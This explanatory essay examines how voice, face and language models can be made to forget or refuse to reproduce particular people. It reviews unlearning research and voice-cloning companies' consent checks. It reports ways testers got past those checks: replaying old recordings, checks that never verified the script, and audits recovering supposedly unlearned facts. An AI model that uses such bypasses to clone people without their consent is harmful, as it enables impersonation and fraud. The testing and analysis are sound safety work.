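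Whether the actor needs removal or output blocking depends on her complaint. If she objects to having contributed to the model, she needs removal, and Bogen and colleagues note that blocking outputs may then be irrelevant. If she objects to being impersonated, removal helps her only if it also stops the impersonation, which it hardly does for voices.

### Retraining without the person's recordings

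Kim and colleagues tested this with VoiceBox, a speech generator that learns to clone voices by filling gaps in recordings. They trained it on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. They picked ten of these speakers at random, with an average of about 20 minutes of recordings each, and trained a second VoiceBox from scratch without them. They gave both models three-second samples of the ten speakers and measured how closely the output matched each voice.

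The original model's speaker similarity was 0.708. The retrained model's was 0.687.

So a model trained without these ten people's voices cloned them almost as well as one trained with them. VoiceBox learns from thousands of speakers how to match whatever voice a user supplies, and removing ten of them barely affects that ability. The original model also scored 0.649 on people outside its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a related problem in language models, where a user can reintroduce forgotten information through the prompt. This happens every time with zero-shot cloning, because the user's sample contains the voice.

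Retraining did eliminate the influence of the ten speakers' recordings, which is all that someone who objects only to contributing could ask for. But it took as much computing as training the first model, and a developer also has to find everything that should be left out. The publisher knows where the actor's ten hours of studio recordings are but may not know about her interviews on other people's podcasts. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with photographs, since a person may appear in the background of someone else's family picture.

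Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to remove someone's data. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes SISA, the best-known version. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains on each one separately and combines the results. When somebody withdraws, the developer retrains only the part that used her data. With 20 equal shards, that is about a twentieth of the work.

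The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If *r* people leave at the same time and their data are scattered at random over *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{r}\right]$$

With 20 shards and 20 requests, this comes to about 13, or nearly two thirds of the original work. Developers also have to set up the shards before training, so they cannot apply the method to a model they have already trained. Bogen and colleagues add that it remains very expensive for large generative models. Even where a developer can afford it, sharding gives the same guarantee as full retraining, so it would do just as little to stop a voice-cloning system from imitating someone.

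### Teaching a model to answer in a random voice

Most unlearning methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. The simplest reverses the original training on one person's recordings, so that the model gets worse at reproducing them. When Kim and colleagues tried this on the ten speakers, the model got worse at cloning everyone. A second method pushed the model's output for the ten speakers away from what it used to produce. This removed their voices, but the speech became so unclear that a speech recogniser got 47% of the words wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that VoiceBox learns voices and pronunciation together, so it is hard to damage one without damaging the other.

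Their own method, teacher-guided unlearning, gives the model a definite alternative to the forgotten voice. It uses two copies of VoiceBox, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that engineers train further:

1. The engineers take a recording of a speaker whom the model should forget, along with its text.
2. The teacher reads the text without any voice sample, so it speaks in a voice that depends on random noise.
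3. The student receives the text and the speaker's recording, as it would in an ordinary cloning request. The engineers train it to produce the teacher's random-voice version instead.
4. The student also keeps practising on other speakers in the usual way, so that it can still clone them.

The replacement voice has to vary. If the student always raised the speaker's pitch by the same amount, for example, someone could lower it again and get the original voice back.

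VoiceBox produces speech by starting with noise and changing it gradually, and at each moment *t* the network predicts which direction to move in. For a forgotten speaker, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert m\odot u_t(x\mid\bar{x})-v_t(w^f,y,x^f_{ctx};\theta^-)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *x̄* is the teacher's reading in a random voice, and *uₜ* is the direction towards it. The student, θ⁻, predicts the direction *vₜ* from the partly formed speech *wᶠ*, the text *y* and the part of the speaker's recording it is given. The mask *m* limits the comparison to the gap the student has to fill. The loss is therefore lowest when the student is given the forgotten speaker's recording and predicts the direction towards somebody else's voice.

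For other speakers, the loss has the same form, but the target is their real recording. The full objective is a weighted sum of the two, with λ set to 0.2:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\lambda L_{\text{remain}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{forget}}$$

Kim and colleagues compared this with the other approaches, including their own simpler method, sample-guided unlearning, which uses another speaker's real recording as the target instead of a teacher model's output.

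| Method | Similarity to the ten speakers | Similarity to other people | Wrong words when cloning the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Reversed training | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing output away from the original | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

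Teacher-guided unlearning reduced similarity to the ten speakers to 0.169 and left similarity to other people at 0.631, close to the original 0.649. For comparison, Kim and colleagues scored pairs of real recordings, which averaged 0.66 for the same person and 0.09 for different people. About a quarter of the pairs from different people scored above 0.17, so 0.169 is a high but plausible score for two different people.

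Twenty-five people rated how similar pairs of recordings sounded, from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar). Clones of the ten speakers averaged 4.44 before unlearning and 1.28 afterwards. Genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged 3.89, lower than the clones before unlearning. The instructions told listeners to consider speaking style and background noise as well as the voice. A clone copies those from the sample, while a real person sounds slightly different on another day.

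Although this method changes the model's parameters, it suppresses the voice rather than removing it. The clearest evidence is that it also worked on speech from outside the training data, where similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. VoiceBox had learned nothing from those recordings that could be removed. During "unlearning", it learned to respond to a particular voice by producing a different one.

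Kim and colleagues had to train VoiceBox on about 15 minutes of each person's speech to make it stop reproducing the ten speakers' voices. An actor who withdraws because she does not want a company training on her voice would have to let it do so once more. She might well agree, but the company should ask her separately and delete the recordings when the retraining is done.

The main experiment used 145,000 further training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model. The method worked about equally well for one, three and ten speakers. Kim and colleagues did not try more than ten, so their results do not show what would happen to the model if a thousand people asked to be removed.

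### Steering the model while it speaks

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a method that avoids the extra training. TruS leaves the model's parameters unchanged and changes its activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it generates speech. It is built on F5-TTS, another voice-cloning system.

They begin by running recordings of 30 other people through the system and averaging the activations. They then take one recording of the person who has opted out, subtract the average from her activations and scale the difference to a length of one. The result, *S*, is a direction pointing from the average speaker towards her. When somebody tries to clone her, TruS replaces the activations *X* with

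$$\bar{X}=X-\alpha(X\cdot S)S$$

The product *X* · *S* measures how far *X* extends in her direction, and the formula subtracts a multiple of that part. With α = 1 it would subtract exactly all of it. Lee and colleagues chose α = 1.2, and since *S* has length one, this leaves

$$\bar{X}\cdot S=(1-\alpha)(X\cdot S)=-0.2\,(X\cdot S)$$

So TruS reverses that part and shrinks it to a fifth of its size. It doesn't change anything at right angles to *S*, which ideally includes the words and the emotion. It also skips the layers and moments where her activations are already close to the average.

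TruS lowered similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data. It did nearly as well for ten people outside the training data, lowering their scores from 0.668 to 0.488, although the system then got more words wrong (3.3% instead of 2.0%). TruS acts only when the sample comes from somebody who has opted out, so other people's clones do not change.

Lee and colleagues also applied teacher-guided unlearning to F5-TTS. It took 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, and similarity to the ten training-data speakers fell only to 0.510. It also made the system worse at cloning other people, with similarity falling from 0.678 to 0.549. Kim and colleagues got much better results with VoiceBox. The method may suit VoiceBox better, or Lee and colleagues may have tuned a competitor's method less carefully than its inventors did. Either way, a developer with a third system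 cannot assume that teacher-guided unlearning will make its clones of a person sound like someone else.

It is also unclear how a TruS clone sounds to a listener. Lee and colleagues relied on software scores and did not report a listening test. The two teams computed similarity with different networks, so the TruS score of 0.477 cannot be compared directly with the average of 0.09 for two strangers. Sample-guided unlearning reduced similarity to 0.106 in the same experiment as TruS, though it nearly ruined the system for everyone else. The TruS score is much higher, so the actor's friends might well still recognise her.

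A test by Kim and colleagues contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that earlier methods cannot protect people outside the training data. The advantage of TruS is speed, because a company can act on a new request with one recording and no training, whereas teacher-guided unlearning needs another round of training for each new group of people.

To use TruS, the company has to keep something that identifies the actor's voice, or the system cannot detect when to act. Bogen and colleagues note that filters in general may require a company to retain information about someone in order to block it. The actor therefore cannot have both complete deletion of her voice data and a lasting block of this kind. A company should tell her this and let her choose. If she wants the block, the company should use what it keeps only for that purpose.

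### Making a face generator forget someone

*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to faces, using a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. The method finds the numbers that correspond to one photograph of a person, then trains the generator to produce a different face from them. The new face differs from the average face in the opposite way, so an unusually narrow face might become a broad one.

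One method for making a generator stop reproducing someone inserts small trainable modules between its layers and leaves the generator itself unchanged. The modules have 1.5 million parameters in total, whereas an earlier method called GUIDE retrained all 28.2 million. A setting in the modules controls how strongly the system forgets the person.

A face-recognition network then compared pictures from before and after the generator was made to forget a person. Similarity fell to 0.00 for the photograph used in training, but averaged 0.18 for other photographs of the same person, where GUIDE averaged 0.23. This gap matters because someone who wants to copy a face can use any photograph they find. When Chen and colleagues made the generator forget three people in sequence, the average rose only to 0.20, while GUIDE's rose to 0.47.

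The experiment used an older type of generator, in a version that produces only faces. It does not show that the same modules would work in a current video generator, which can also animate a photograph supplied by the user.

### Facts that only seem forgotten

A language model can also learn facts about a person, and retraining is more useful for removing these than for removing a voice. A user can supply the actor's voice with a short recording, but a user who does not know her postcode cannot supply it, and a model that never learned it cannot reveal it.

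In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that need less computation achieve the same result. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained language models to memorise these details. They then used five unlearning methods to make the models forget selected details, and audited the models with full access to their inner workings.

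Auditors recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one method had supposedly made a model forget. The method had appeared to work perfectly because the model produced nonsense when asked for one. Another method trained the model to decline such questions. The model had then forgotten 82% of the birth-year information by Hu and colleagues' measure, but this figure fell to 3% under audit. The auditors did no better than chance on a model trained without the selected details.

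The postcode test covered only five of the invented people, so the exact percentage is less informative than the comparison with retraining. The methods that need less computation than retraining had trained the models not to give the answers but had left the answers in the parameters. Someone who had downloaded the model could have carried out this audit, but an outsider using a chatbot on a company's website could not.

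Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, had more durable results. They train a model to answer "No idea" to the questions it should forget, and to answer other questions just as it did before. To compare the model's word probabilities *P* with the desired ones *Q*, they use a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

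where *D*ₖₗ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Some older methods reward a model for getting the forgotten answers more and more wrong, without limit, and eventually damage everything else it can do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit. It also exerts little force at the start, when "No idea" is still a very unlikely answer, so the model changes gently and engineers can train it for longer.

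They tested this on 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They put each question in many different ways and counted it as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Accuracy fell from 76% to 0%. They also checked whether later training on unrelated material would bring the facts back. It raised accuracy only from 1% to 3% after a longer unlearning run, but from 1% to 48% after an older unlearning method.

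Facts about people were harder to erase. Singh and colleagues made a model forget ten famous people at once, and its accuracy on questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%. When they asked it to fill in missing words instead, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 16.3%. The model also lost knowledge it should have kept, as its accuracy on related questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. When they made it forget 20 people, it still answered 16.9% of the questions about them correctly. The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, so we don't know whether the method works on much larger ones.

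A company can also undo its own unlearning by accident. Developers often compress a model before release by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Khan and Sohel (2026) found in *DurableUn* that this could restore forgotten material. With one unlearning method, accuracy on that material rose from 0.8% to 15.1% after compression. Their own method reliably prevented this, but it left the model only about 5% accurate on the material it was supposed to keep, compared with over 50% for most other methods.

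The evidence on whether compression brings back removed material is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that it revealed little or nothing after their unlearning method, and Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little. Khan and Sohel saw material return only when the unlearning changes sat in a separate add-on, and the effect disappeared when they merged the add-on into the main model. A company should therefore test the compressed version that its customers will use.

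More generally, tests based on a model's answers can miss how little the model has changed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to language models and measured how much each one changed the model internally. Methods that seemed about equally good at making a model forget had very different internal effects, and some changed almost nothing. The researchers caution that a large internal change does not prove removal either. If a company tells the actor that its chatbot no longer answers questions about her, she still does not know whether the company has removed anything from the model.

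All these studies of language models concern facts, and none tests whether a model can still write like a particular person. Forgetting facts would probably not prevent imitation, since a user can put samples of that person's writing in the prompt.

### Keeping a person in a separate file

Removal is difficult with these methods because training has mixed the person's data with everyone else's in one set of parameters. A publisher can avoid this by leaving the general speech system unchanged and putting everything learned from the actor's recordings into a dedicated model, kept as a separate file. If the publisher deletes that file and its backups, the general system is exactly what it was before she signed. This is a kind of sharding with one person in each shard, so deleting hers requires no retraining.

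Taking out the actor's add-on stops the speech system from reproducing her. In the face experiment, removal has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues' add-on makes a generator forget someone, so anyone who takes it out gets back the original generator, which can reproduce that person.

For this to work, the publisher has to keep the actor's recordings out of the general system's training data while the dedicated model is in use. It also must not train other models on audio that the dedicated model generates. In teacher-guided unlearning, one copy of VoiceBox learns from speech that another copy generated, and a general model could pick up the actor's voice in the same way. Deleting her file would then not remove what the general model had learned from her.

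Fan and colleagues tested partial separation in a system that classifies pictures of faces by attributes such as age group. The system keeps a separate entry for each person, made from features of that person's pictures, and deletes the entry on request. After a short round of further training, it is ready for use again up to 55 times faster than with full retraining. But the main model had already trained on the same people's pictures, so Fan and colleagues do not claim that deleting an entry removes all the information the system holds about someone. Because the system only classifies pictures, the experiment also provides no direct evidence about voice generators.

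The publisher might face a similar problem without knowing it. If it buys a general system that somebody else trained on millions of hours of speech, her old audiobooks may be among the training data. Deleting the dedicated model would still remove what was learned from her ten hours, but not what the general system had already learned from the audiobooks. The publisher should ask its supplier what the training data contained, and tell her if the supplier will not say.

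A publisher with 30 narrators is better off keeping a separate file for each than training one model on all of them, even though one model is easier to maintain. When a narrator left, the publisher could delete her file. With a single model, it would have to retrain for the other 29, try one of the unreliable methods above, or go on using a model trained on her voice.

She still needs the block on the publisher's own systems, but deleting the file, unlike any of the unlearning methods, gives her a result that an auditor can check without similarity scores. The auditor can confirm that the file is gone from the servers and backups, and that the system has no voice profile to load under her name.

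### Files that other people already have

Deletion works only while the publisher and its contractors have all the copies, which is no longer the case once a developer releases a model's parameters openly. The Qwen team released its speech models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission that is expressly irrevocable. Even if the team could revoke it, people would still have the files on their computers, and the team cannot disable them.

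The developer can publish a new version that no longer clones a particular person. This helps with users who update, but someone who wants to clone her can keep the old version. Her request is therefore much more effective if she makes it before release, when the developer can build it into the only version that exists.

Kim and colleagues hope that unlearning will let developers release speech models they now keep closed for fear of misuse. That hope is reasonable for people who ask to be removed before a model is released, but most people will learn that it can clone their voice only after it is public.

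Protection built into a downloaded file may not last either. Kim and colleagues tested whether someone could retrain an unlearned VoiceBox to clone the ten speakers again. A short recording of each speaker was not enough. Longer recordings worked, but the model could then no longer clone other people. Kim and colleagues point out that anyone with that much audio could train another speech model on it instead. This is a fair defence of their method, but the speaker can still be cloned. Khan and Sohel add that people who download an unlearned language model may compress it to fit their own computers, which could unintentionally bring back erased information.

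Openly releasing the actor's dedicated model would be worse for her than releasing a general system, because it would give strangers a ready-to-use file made from ten hours of her speech. She would also lose her only reliable form of removal. A publisher that wants to release such a file should ask her permission for this separately, and tell her before she signs that nobody will be able to take the file back.

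## When developers should refuse to reproduce a person

Refusing to make a replica avoids the difficulty of withdrawing it later. But a developer that refused every request would also turn away an actor who wants a replica of herself, so it needs a way to decide which requests to refuse.

The developer's default matters a great deal when it knows nothing about the person's wishes. It can follow an opt-out rule and make the replica unless she has objected, or follow an opt-in rule and refuse until somebody shows that she agreed.

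### Who has to act first

An opt-out rule suits uses that few people mind and anyone can easily stop. Many people mind having their voice cloned, and stopping it is hard. An actor would have to learn that a service exists, find its opt-out form, prove who she is, and then do the same at every other company. Her silence is therefore poor evidence that she agreed. If she misses even one company, a fraudster can use it to clone her voice, and his phone call will be over before she hears of it.

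An opt-in rule puts the work of showing consent on the person who wants the replica. He knows which service he is using and why, and if the actor has agreed, he can usually ask her to record a sentence saying so. The rule needs exceptions for people who have a good reason to go ahead but cannot get consent, such as satirists and widows.

OpenAI used both rules in one product. Its video app, Sora, let people add their own face and voice as a "character" that could appear in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes an opt-in arrangement in which only the person decided who could use her character, and she could revoke access at any time. OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures who had not opted in. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reports that, after criticism of abusive deepfakes, OpenAI let people narrow their permission, for example by keeping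 themselves out of political videos or banning certain words. This resembles the tiered consent that some biobanks offer and has the same weakness, because somebody or something has to decide which videos count as political.

For copyrighted characters, OpenAI began with an opt-out rule. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that the company would not accept a single request covering a studio's whole catalogue and expected owners to report each violation. Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants as a dictator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said he wanted a system closer to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

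Dead people could not opt in or out. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted over videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's presenter Mister Rogers only after estates and an actors' union protested. King has an estate that can protest, but most dead people have nobody watching a video app on their behalf.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, so the closure isn't evidence that the likeness feature failed. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the developer version. OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora after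 any final export period.

### What companies ask for as proof

OpenAI still offers voice cloning, but only to customers it has approved. The customer uploads two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that she owns the voice and consents to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The other is a sample of up to a minute for OpenAI to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if she departs from the script or the two voices do not match.

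The sentence does not name the customer or mention any use. It shows that the actor agreed to a model, but any other terms would have to be in her contract with the publisher. OpenAI's developer guide warns that a deleted or revoked voice will stop loading, so permission can end, but it does not explain how a speaker would revoke permission.

Microsoft asks for a similar recording, in which the speaker gives her own name and names the company that will create and use a synthetic version of her voice. This is better, because the statement would not apply to a different company that later obtained the voice. It would also have helped Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who say their clients told them they were recording research material and test scripts. Either of them would surely have asked questions if handed a statement about a synthetic voice. However, the speaker says only that she is "aware"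 of the plan, which does not mean she agrees to it. Microsoft could easily add the words "and I agree".

The voice company ElevenLabs sells two kinds of clone. An instant clone needs less than two minutes of audio and no training, while a professional clone involves fine-tuning a model on about half an hour of audio. The company's *Voice cloning* states that both include a check that the user is the person speaking in the samples. Its *Safety* mentions the check only for professional clones, which leaves some doubt about whether instant clones include it.

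ElevenLabs does not let a user make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with that person's consent, according to *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*. The other person has to make the clone in her own account and can then share it through a private link. This would suit the audiobook actor well, because she would hold the account containing her model and the publisher would only borrow it. The publisher also could not take the model file, since nobody can export a clone, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning* help page.

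Under ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy*, updated on 24 November 2026, a person can withdraw consent to any processing that relies on consent. ElevenLabs keeps the data it generates about her voice for at most three years after her last contact with the company, unless the law requires or allows longer. Opting out of having her data used for training affects only later training. Someone who discovers a clone that a stranger made can report it through a form linked from ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*.

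xAI's guide to cloning described no consent check in May 2026. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a customer could upload a clip of up to two minutes and start using the voice immediately, and the developers' interface required nothing except the audio file. The guide says much less about xAI's website, where customers could also create voices, so the website may have asked for more. The service covered the United States except Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data, though xAI does not give that as the reason.

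Deleting a voice from xAI also deletes the recording it was made from, and any application that later tries to use the voice gets an error. But the voice belongs to the customer's team, so a speaker who is not on the team has to persuade a member to delete it.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page lists using someone's image without consent among the kinds of misuse that Google's software and human reviewers look for. This may catch a person who makes hundreds of fake pictures, but it is less likely to help the subject of a single convincing one, because reviewers cannot tell from the picture whether she agreed.

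### What happened when people tested the checks

In March 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services. It picked companies with different approaches to safety and tried to clone the voice of one of its employees from existing recordings, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. It also sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies.

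IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that four of the six, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked the testers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Lehrman and Sage are suing Lovo. Resemble AI required a live recording, so the testers played the old recording aloud from a computer. Descript required the user to record a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami described as hard to fake without a clone from another service. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone, Resemble AI charged $1, and the other four were free.

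A test with one employee's voice is enough to show that a tick-box stops nobody from cloning a voice, though it cannot show how often people clone strangers. A company that uses only a tick-box reproduces anyone by default, because it relies entirely on the word of the person who wants the clone. The box resembles an opt-in rule only because it mentions consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommended that companies add a technical means of confirming the speaker's consent.

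Sixteen months later, law students at UCLA tested Speechify again. Their findings are in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud, but the students reported that the software never checked the words, so users could say anything. They could also skip the script by uploading a file. The students cloned a private individual and Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

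The complaint is one side's case against one company, but its central claim is easy to verify and fits what Consumer Reports found. A company should not advertise a check that it does not carry out, because a speaker who sees the script may conclude that nobody could clone her without her help.

Speechify has since tightened the service it sells to developers. Until September 2026, a developer declared consent by sending the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes what replaced this:

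1. The developer asks Speechify for a phrase when the speaker is ready to record. The phrase works once and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads it aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and checks the words against the phrase it issued.
4. It also checks that the person reading is the person whose voice the developer wants to clone.
5. It keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

On 23 September, Speechify began refusing cloning requests made the old way. It gave developers much less notice than its usual 12 months because, it said, cloning without a check was "a safety liability". Existing clones were unaffected, including any backed only by a name and an email address. The new rules also apply to developers, whereas the students had tested the products that Speechify sells to the public.

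When a strict service requires the speaker to read a new phrase, nobody can pass the check with an old recording, which was enough to get past Resemble AI. But somebody who has already cloned the actor's voice with a lax service, or with a downloaded model such as Qwen3-TTS, can make that clone read the phrase. The harm is smaller than it sounds, because anyone who can do this already has her voice and gains at most a better copy. Still, a strict company protects her mainly from people who would not bother to look elsewhere.

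### The trouble with opt-out lists

A company could instead let people register their voices and refuse any request that matches. Software would compare each new sample with every voice on the list. If it wrongly declares a match with probability *f* in each comparison, and the list holds *N* voices, the chance of blocking an innocent request is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the list holds 10,000 voices and the software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons. The formula gives 9.5%, so nearly one innocent request in ten would fail. With 100,000 voices, 63% would fail.

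Most of the people blocked would be innocent. If one request in 1,000 is a real attempt to copy somebody on the list, and the software always catches it, the company would also turn away about 95 innocent people for each real attempt. Staff who review the blocked requests would soon learn to expect false alarms.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because some people have more ordinary voices than others. An innocent request would produce 0.1 false matches on average, so if everybody affected matched two entries, the list would block about 5% of people instead of 9.5%. But it would block the same people each time, so trying again would not help them.

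The company could demand a closer match before it blocks anyone. It would need a false match rate of about one per million comparisons to bring wrongful refusals down to 1% with 10,000 voices on the list. But a stricter setting misses more genuine matches, particularly when the recording is noisy, so the people on the list would get less protection.

Checking a speaker against her own sample takes one comparison, however many customers the company has. At the same setting, a stranger would pass by chance once in 100,000 attempts. Genuine speakers will sometimes fail because of a cold or a cheap microphone, but they can try again. An older ElevenLabs page, *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, describes a version of this check that gave the user ten seconds to read a text aloud. She had five attempts, then could ask staff to verify her voice manually.

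Opt-out lists also require the company to hold something that identifies each voice, so the people most anxious to avoid a cloning company would have to give it a voiceprint. The same is true of TruS, the method that steers a model away from particular voices. According to ElevenLabs' privacy policy, voice checks may involve biometric data. If a voiceprint is stolen, its owner can't change it like a password. Some cloning systems, including Qwen3-TTS, can reproduce a voice from a speaker embedding alone. If a company stored its list in a form that such a system accepts, a thief could use it to clone the people who had most wanted to prevent that.

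A list of names avoids this problem, and it is useful for image generators and chatbots, where users often type a name. It does not stop a user who uploads a recording or photograph without saying whose it is. It would also block requests from people who share a name with someone on the list.

People who sound alike cause problems for both approaches. Suppose the actor registers her voice, and her sister, who sounds very like her, wants to clone her own voice. The list would block the sister, who has as much right to her voice as the actor has to hers. With a consent check, the sister can read the phrase and get her clone. But she could probably also pass the check with the actor's recordings, and comparing voices with software cannot determine which sister made them. For a professional clone, the company can reasonably also ask for a name and some proof of identity.

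An opt-out list still makes sense as a second safeguard for the voices that fraudsters most want. ElevenLabs blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices. At the error rate above, a list of 500 voices would stop about one innocent request in 200. The company could ask those people for better evidence instead of refusing them outright.

### Someone who is losing her speech

A wrongful refusal is a nuisance for most users, but it could leave a woman with motor neurone disease speaking through a stranger's synthetic voice for the rest of her life. She may have plenty of recordings from before she fell ill, but her speech is now slurred, so a live reading of a consent phrase will not match them. Later she may be unable to read the phrase aloud at all.

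The standard advice for people who fail the check does not help her. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* suggests speaking in a similar style to the uploaded audio, or waiting 24 hours and trying again. Support staff can clear her failed attempts, but she then faces the same test. ElevenLabs says one purpose of its technology is to restore voices to people who have lost them, so it presumably has another process for them.

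Any company that requires a live voice check needs such a route, handled by a person. The woman could confirm her wishes on a video call, using a keyboard or an eye-tracker if necessary, while a relative or speech therapist vouches for the old recordings. A relative's word alone should not be enough while she can still communicate. A fraudster could try to exploit this, but staging a video call with an ill person is much harder than ticking a box. The company should decide within days, because she may be able to use the first weeks to correct how the voice sounds.

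Clinics could prevent much of the problem by having patients record a consent statement soon after diagnosis, along with the speech they want to preserve.

Age limits create a similar problem. ElevenLabs forbids users from uploading recordings of anyone under 18. This protects most children, but it would also exclude a girl who is about to lose her speech. A company should make an exception for her if her parents and doctor support the request and she wants the synthetic voice.

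### Five questions before reproducing someone

A developer can handle requests for voices, images and text with the same five questions, though the evidence differs.

1. *Is the person identifiable?* A name, a face or a recognisable voice is enough, and so is a description that fits only one person, such as "the head of my daughter's school". If the request does not point to anyone in particular, there is nobody to ask. OpenAI lets developers create a voice from a written description without a consent recording, provided they do not ask it to imitate a named person.
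2. *Would the output pass as hers?* The developer should consider the people who will eventually see or hear it, since the user already knows where it came from. A cloned voice or a realistic photograph usually would pass, and a cartoon would not. If it would not, the developer can go ahead, subject to its other rules.
3. *What shows that she agreed?* For a voice, she can read a fresh phrase. For a face, she can record a short live video. For text, the user may be the person herself, or she may be able to approve the words before anybody sends them.
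4. *Does her agreement cover this use?* Permission to narrate a novel does not extend to an advertisement. The developer should compare the request with the uses, audience and time limit that she accepted.
5. *If she has not agreed, does an exception apply?* Satire, reporting, biography and private remembrance can justify some replicas without consent. No exception should cover sexual images.

If there is no answer to the fifth question, the developer should refuse and, where it can, offer something similar that does not reproduce the person.

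For text, the decision depends mostly on the second question. A chatbot cannot identify who wrote the letters a user pastes into it, and text has no voiceprint to check. Many harmless requests also mention real people. If developers treated all of them as attempts at impersonation, a student could not ask for a dialogue between two politicians.

Imitating a writer's style does little harm to her identity. An essay in the style of a living columnist is not a statement by her unless someone puts her name on it. She may still lose work because people can get a passable imitation for free. That is a real complaint, but it is about competition, and a rule against impersonation will not settle it.

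Quoting a person does not require her consent, because a quotation reports what she actually said, but the words have to be accurate. A chatbot that invents a sentence and attributes it to her in quotation marks has produced the kind of output that consent is supposed to control, even if the user only asked for a summary of her views. Reading a real quotation aloud in a clone of her voice also goes further than quoting, because she may have written the sentence but never spoken it, and the tone of the cloned voice can change what it means.

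Role-play is usually acceptable if everyone taking part knows that it is invented. A woman who wants to practise asking for a pay rise can describe her manager in a few sentences and let the chatbot play him. The developer has more reason to hesitate if she uploads three years of his emails so that the chatbot can predict what he will accept, because the result is close to a mimetic model of him made without his consent. The chatbot should drop the role if she asks what her real manager thinks.

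Speaking in someone's name means producing words that other people will take as that person's own. If a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter from the landlord confirming that the rent is paid, the chatbot should refuse to write it. But it can draft a letter for another person to approve, as human assistants have always done for their employers, because nobody is deceived when that person reads the draft and signs it. An AI agent that sends messages by itself should need a person's authorisation before it sends one in that person's name.

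The table applies the questions to some typical requests.

| Request | What the developer should do | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new chapter in the voice on an uploaded clip | Ask the speaker to record a fresh phrase and check what she agreed to | The recording would pass as hers |
| Read it in the voice of "a warm Scottish woman in her forties" | Make it | The description fits many people |
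| Write a column in a living journalist's style | Write it, without her name on it | Readers would not take it as hers |
| Write a landlord's letter confirming that the rent is paid | Refuse, and offer a letter asking him to confirm it | The reader would rely on it as his |
| Play the user's manager in a rehearsal | Play the part from the user's description | Nobody else will take it as his |
| Make a realistic picture of a minister taking a bribe | Offer a cartoon, or make it if it is plainly satire and carries a clear label | People could mistake it for evidence |
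| Recreate the user's own voice from before an illness | Send it to a person for review | A live voice check would wrongly fail |

### Hosted services, custom training and open release

A company that runs the system on its own servers can ask these questions every time, and can correct a mistake by switching off a voice the same day the speaker objects. This control gives it a continuing duty. If the actor agreed only to audiobooks, the company should notice when a customer starts generating sales calls in her voice, and suspend the voice until someone explains.

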